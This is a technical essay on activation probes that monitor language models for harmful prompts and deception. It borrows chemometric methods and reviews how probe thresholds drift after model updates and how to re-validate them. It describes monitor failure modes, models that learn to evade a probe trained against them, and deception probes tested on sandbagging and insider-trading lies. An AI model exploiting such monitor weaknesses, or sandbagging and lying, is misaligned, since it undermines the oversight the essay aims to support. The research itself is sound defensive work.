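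*c* = *N*ₕ*h*/*h*₀ + *N*ᵥ*v*/*v*₀

Here *h* is a distance within the model, such as *T*², and *v* is a residual, such as *Q*. Their averages over the genuine samples are *h*₀ and *v*₀, and *N*ₕ and *N*ᵥ are degrees of freedom estimated from how much the distances vary. In the two-wavelength example, both degrees of freedom are 1, *h*₀ is 1 and *v*₀ is 0.01. The ordinary sample has a *c* of 1, the sample far along the component has 25, and the sample off the component has 101. The limit is 5.99, which 5% of genuine samples exceed.

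Two-class methods can catch more known attacks because they use what is known about the alternatives. Suppose familiar activations vary independently in 50 directions with a standard deviation of 1, and a known attack shifts them by 3 in one direction. At a false positive rate of 5%, a two-class classifier that has learned this direction catches 91% of the attacks. *T*² over all 50 directions catches only about 22%, because ordinary variation in the other 49 makes the shift harder to detect. But if a new attack shifts the activations by 10 in a perpendicular direction, the classifier catches only 5%, the same as its false positive rate, while *T*² catches nearly all.

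Some methods fall in between. Pomerantsev and Rodionova (2018), in *Multiclass partial least squares discriminant analysis*, distinguish "hard" PLS-DA, which assigns every sample to exactly one class, from a "soft" version that can assign a sample to several classes or none. A developer can get much the same benefit by running a probe for known attacks alongside a distance measure that flags unfamiliar inputs. The false positives from the two checks add up, so each check needs a stricter threshold.

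### Whether harmless text forms one class

One-class modelling works best when the genuine class is narrow. Milk varies with breed, feed and season, but harmless text varies much more, since it includes recipes, computer code, crime fiction and lessons on network security. A single component model can describe such a mixture poorly. Suppose harmless texts form two equal-sized clusters, centred at −10 and +10 in some direction, each with a standard deviation of 1. A text at 0 is ten standard deviations from either cluster, but it is at the overall mean, so its *T*² is 0.

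A probe's scores can vary widely among harmless prompts, and among harmful ones. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four models, using 450 prompts from XSTest, a dataset whose safe prompts contain alarming words. At their default threshold, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions from another dataset, but 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of those in a second dataset.

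"Harmless" is therefore probably too broad for one model, but a narrower class may work. An agent that only handles refunds, with a fixed system prompt and a few tools, produces much more uniform conversations than a general chatbot. Honesty is harder to model because an honest answer and a lie about the same refund may differ less than two honest answers about different subjects. *T*² and *Q* would then mostly measure differences in subject.

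### Detectors after a model update

Familiar inputs can also produce unfamiliar activations if the language model has changed. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes for harmful prompts on one version of a model, set a threshold for a false positive rate of 1%, and applied both unchanged to a later version. They ran 18 such tests on 16 public updates. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, but the false positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in another. The table shows seven of the tests.

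| Update | AUROC | False positive rate, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 0.917 → 0.911 | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 0.920 → 0.921 | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct | 0.909 → 0.913 | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 0.916 → 0.916 | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.978 → 0.973 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% |
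| OLMo 2 7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 0.973 → 0.976 | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B, supervised to preference training | 0.986 → 0.986 | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% |

(The ratios are averages over 1,000 random divisions of the data. For the first Mistral update, the average rate itself rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.)

AUROC may not reflect such large changes because it depends only on how the scores are ranked. If harmless scores are normally distributed, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. An update that raises every score by one standard deviation increases the false positive rate at that threshold to 9.2% but leaves the ranking unchanged. Shire and Kim found that changes in the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores predicted the change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases. The change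 in the mean alone was enough in 46 cases.

In the tests that started from base models, Shire and Kim gave the instruct versions raw text instead of their usual chat format, which may have added to the shift. For OLMo, the format and the weights both changed at supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example answers.

Sometimes the ranking gets worse too. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested probes for four tasks on two models after 12 kinds of update. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests. Low-rank fine-tuning, which trains only a small addition to the weights, did so in 43% of tests, and in 54% when applied to a quantized model. The rate also differed by task. It was 57% for probes that detected private information and 8% for probes that separated safe from unsafe requests. Many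 of the 2,520 tests share a dataset and an update, so these percentages come from far fewer independent cases.

Probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The activations therefore still contained most of the relevant information, but the old probe weights no longer decoded it correctly.

It is unclear why Duan found much larger drops in AUROC than Shire and Kim did. The models, tasks and training data all differed. Duan's probes also read only the last token, while Shire and Kim averaged over many tokens. When Shire and Kim read only the last token, one update lowered AUROC by 0.048, so pooling may explain part of the difference.

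The angle between the old and new directions is a poor substitute for measuring performance. Tsatsos compared each base model with two successors, a chat model and one trained on the answers of a stronger reasoning model. The difference between the class means rotated by 17° to 35°, but the old probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest. If the classes were spherical and equally spread, a 30° rotation would preserve 87% (cos 30°) of their separation along the old direction, which would lower an AUROC of 0.92 only to 0.89. Rotation into directions perpendicular to the probe's weights lowers AUROC even less.

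### Calibration transfer

Chemists face a similar problem when they move a classifier to another spectrometer. They measure the same samples on both instruments and learn to convert the new spectra into the form the classifier expects. A full conversion between spectra with 4,200 points needs 17.6 million coefficients, far too many to estimate from a few dozen samples. *Piecewise direct standardization* predicts each point on the old instrument from a small window of points on the new one:

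old reading at *j* ≈ constant + weighted sum of new readings from *j* − *k* to *j* + *k*

With *k* = 2, each point needs only five weights and a constant. The method works because instruments mostly shift or blur a spectrum locally. The dimensions of an activation vector have no meaningful order, so a window of neighbouring ones would be arbitrary. A developer can instead run the same texts, which don't need labels, through the old and new models and fit a map between all the dimensions. The fit can either penalise large coefficients (a ridge map) or allow only rotations and reflections (a Procrustes map).

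Duan tried such a map in 216 tests. A probe needed repair in 111 of them, and Duan counted the map as successful in all 111. The criterion was lenient, since recovering half of the lost AUROC was enough, but recovery was usually close to complete. For private information, AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

Restoring the ranking doesn't necessarily restore the threshold. Shire and Kim ran nine tests, mostly on base-to-instruct updates. After realignment, the false positive rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all nine tests with a ridge map and in six with a Procrustes map. Resetting the threshold worked much better. They ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and set the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceeded. The average false positive rate was then within 2% of its target in all nine tests. But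 resetting the threshold doesn't restore lost sensitivity. After the first Mistral update in the table, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, down from 39.6% before the update.

Another approach describes each text by its relation to shared reference texts, much as a chemist might compare a sample with standards. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) replaces each activation with its angles to the activations of 300 or 600 "anchor" texts. This gives one number per anchor, so a probe can move between models with different numbers of dimensions. On average, transferred probes kept at least 85% of the AUROC above chance, but results varied widely. AUROC fell only from 0.994 to 0.992 on science questions, but from 0.891 to 0.725 on TruthfulQA, leaving 58% of the original improvement over chance.

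Chemists can also train a classifier on data from several measurement sessions so that they don't have to correct each new one. In *Intersession reproducibility of mass spectrometry profiles*, Bigbee, Hauskrecht and colleagues (2007) found that classifiers trained on blood spectra from multiple sessions adapted to the differences between sessions and predicted later data better. A developer could similarly train one probe on activations from several versions of a model, if the activation dimensions correspond across versions.

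### Removing nuisance directions and selecting useful ones

If a known condition such as temperature disturbs the spectra, chemists can remove its effect with *external parameter orthogonalization*:

1. Measure the same samples under several values of the condition.
2. Subtract spectra of the same sample from each other, which leaves mainly the effect of the condition.
3. Find the main principal components of these differences and put them in the columns of a matrix *V*.
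4. Replace every spectrum *x* with *x* − *VV*ᵀ*x*, and refit the classifier.

A probe developer could run the same texts through the model with different templates and remove the directions in which their activations differ. Those directions may also carry some of the signal the probe needs. If the class difference has a cosine of 0.6 with a nuisance direction, removing that direction leaves the class difference with 80% of its length. If the developer instead varies system prompts that change whether the model lies, the method could remove most of the information about deception.

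Yoo and Skapars instead looked for directions to keep. To find the transferable components mentioned earlier, they averaged the activations within each of 59 honest and 172 deceptive role-play answers, autoscaled the results and extracted 100 principal components. They then added components one at a time, as long as the AUROC on labelled test data improved. They still fitted the probe's weights only to the role-play data.

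In cross-validation, this search selected 8 to 15 components on average and raised AUROC by 0.22 on reports of insider trading and 0.23 on sandbagging. Choosing the same number of components by variance did much worse on both. Yoo and Skapars also tried a method that needs no labels from the new data. For each component, GPT-5-mini read the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring role-play examples, described the contrast between them, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful that contrast would be for detecting deception elsewhere. The highest rating was 6, which 19 components received in both of two runs.

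| Test data | All dimensions | 19 components chosen by GPT-5-mini | Search using test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider-trading reports | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

On a third dataset, in which the model had to confirm or deny its insider trading, the full probe already reached 0.874, leaving little room for improvement.

Plain-language descriptions can evidently help find directions that transfer, but the evidence comes from one model and one training dataset. The researchers also used a layer that an earlier analysis had found best for transfer between datasets, which may have improved these results. The chemists have firmer grounds for removing a direction, because their repeated measurements of the same sample show how the condition affects it.

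### When to re-validate, and with which samples

Any change to the model's weights is a reason to re-validate the detector, however brief the training. In Shire and Kim's experiments on a Mistral model, 25 steps of fine-tuning on safety data from PKU-SafeRLHF raised the false positive rate to 21 times its target at the worst layer. The same number of steps on ordinary instructions raised it to 1.6 times the target. Further training didn't make the increase larger, although each dataset had only one training run. Unlike a spectrometer, which doesn't adapt to the classifier that uses its data, a model trained against its detector may also stop triggering it while the behaviour continues. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports this for a fixed probe.

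The first round of fine-tuning may deserve the most thorough check. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the accuracy of probes for a different task on OLMo 2 7B rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off. The false positive rates in Shire and Kim's tests of the same model followed a similar pattern. But later updates need checking too, given the large change between two instruct versions of Mistral. Quantization seems to need only a spot check.

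When a probe is used with a new system prompt, tool or group of users, the developer should also test it on conversations from that setting. If a growing share of conversations exceeds the limits for *T*² or *Q*, the developer should label a random sample of them, because these distances don't measure whether the probe's decisions are still correct.

Shire and Kim compared ways to detect when a false positive rate had at least doubled or halved. A rule based on AUROC caught 2% of such cases. A general test for any change in the distribution of harmless scores caught 97%, but raised an alarm in 46% of the cases without such a change. Measuring the rate directly, by counting how many stored harmless prompts exceeded the old threshold, caught 94% with false alarms in 11%, which makes it the better routine check.

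The developer has to keep the texts themselves, because old scores can't show how a new model will respond. About 1,000 independent harmless conversations are enough to reset a threshold for a 1% false positive rate, though not to verify that rate precisely. Measuring sensitivity also requires labelled positives, ideally 75 to 100 of each important type. The developer should also store the old model's activations before retiring it, in order to fit a map between the models later.

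Testing with stored prompts can reveal a change in the model but not a change in what users send, so the collection regularly needs new prompts from current traffic. A stored harmful request remains a valid test for the next model, but a stored lie was the old model's answer, and reading a lie may not produce the same activations as telling one. Re-validating a deception detector therefore requires collecting and labelling new answers from the updated model.
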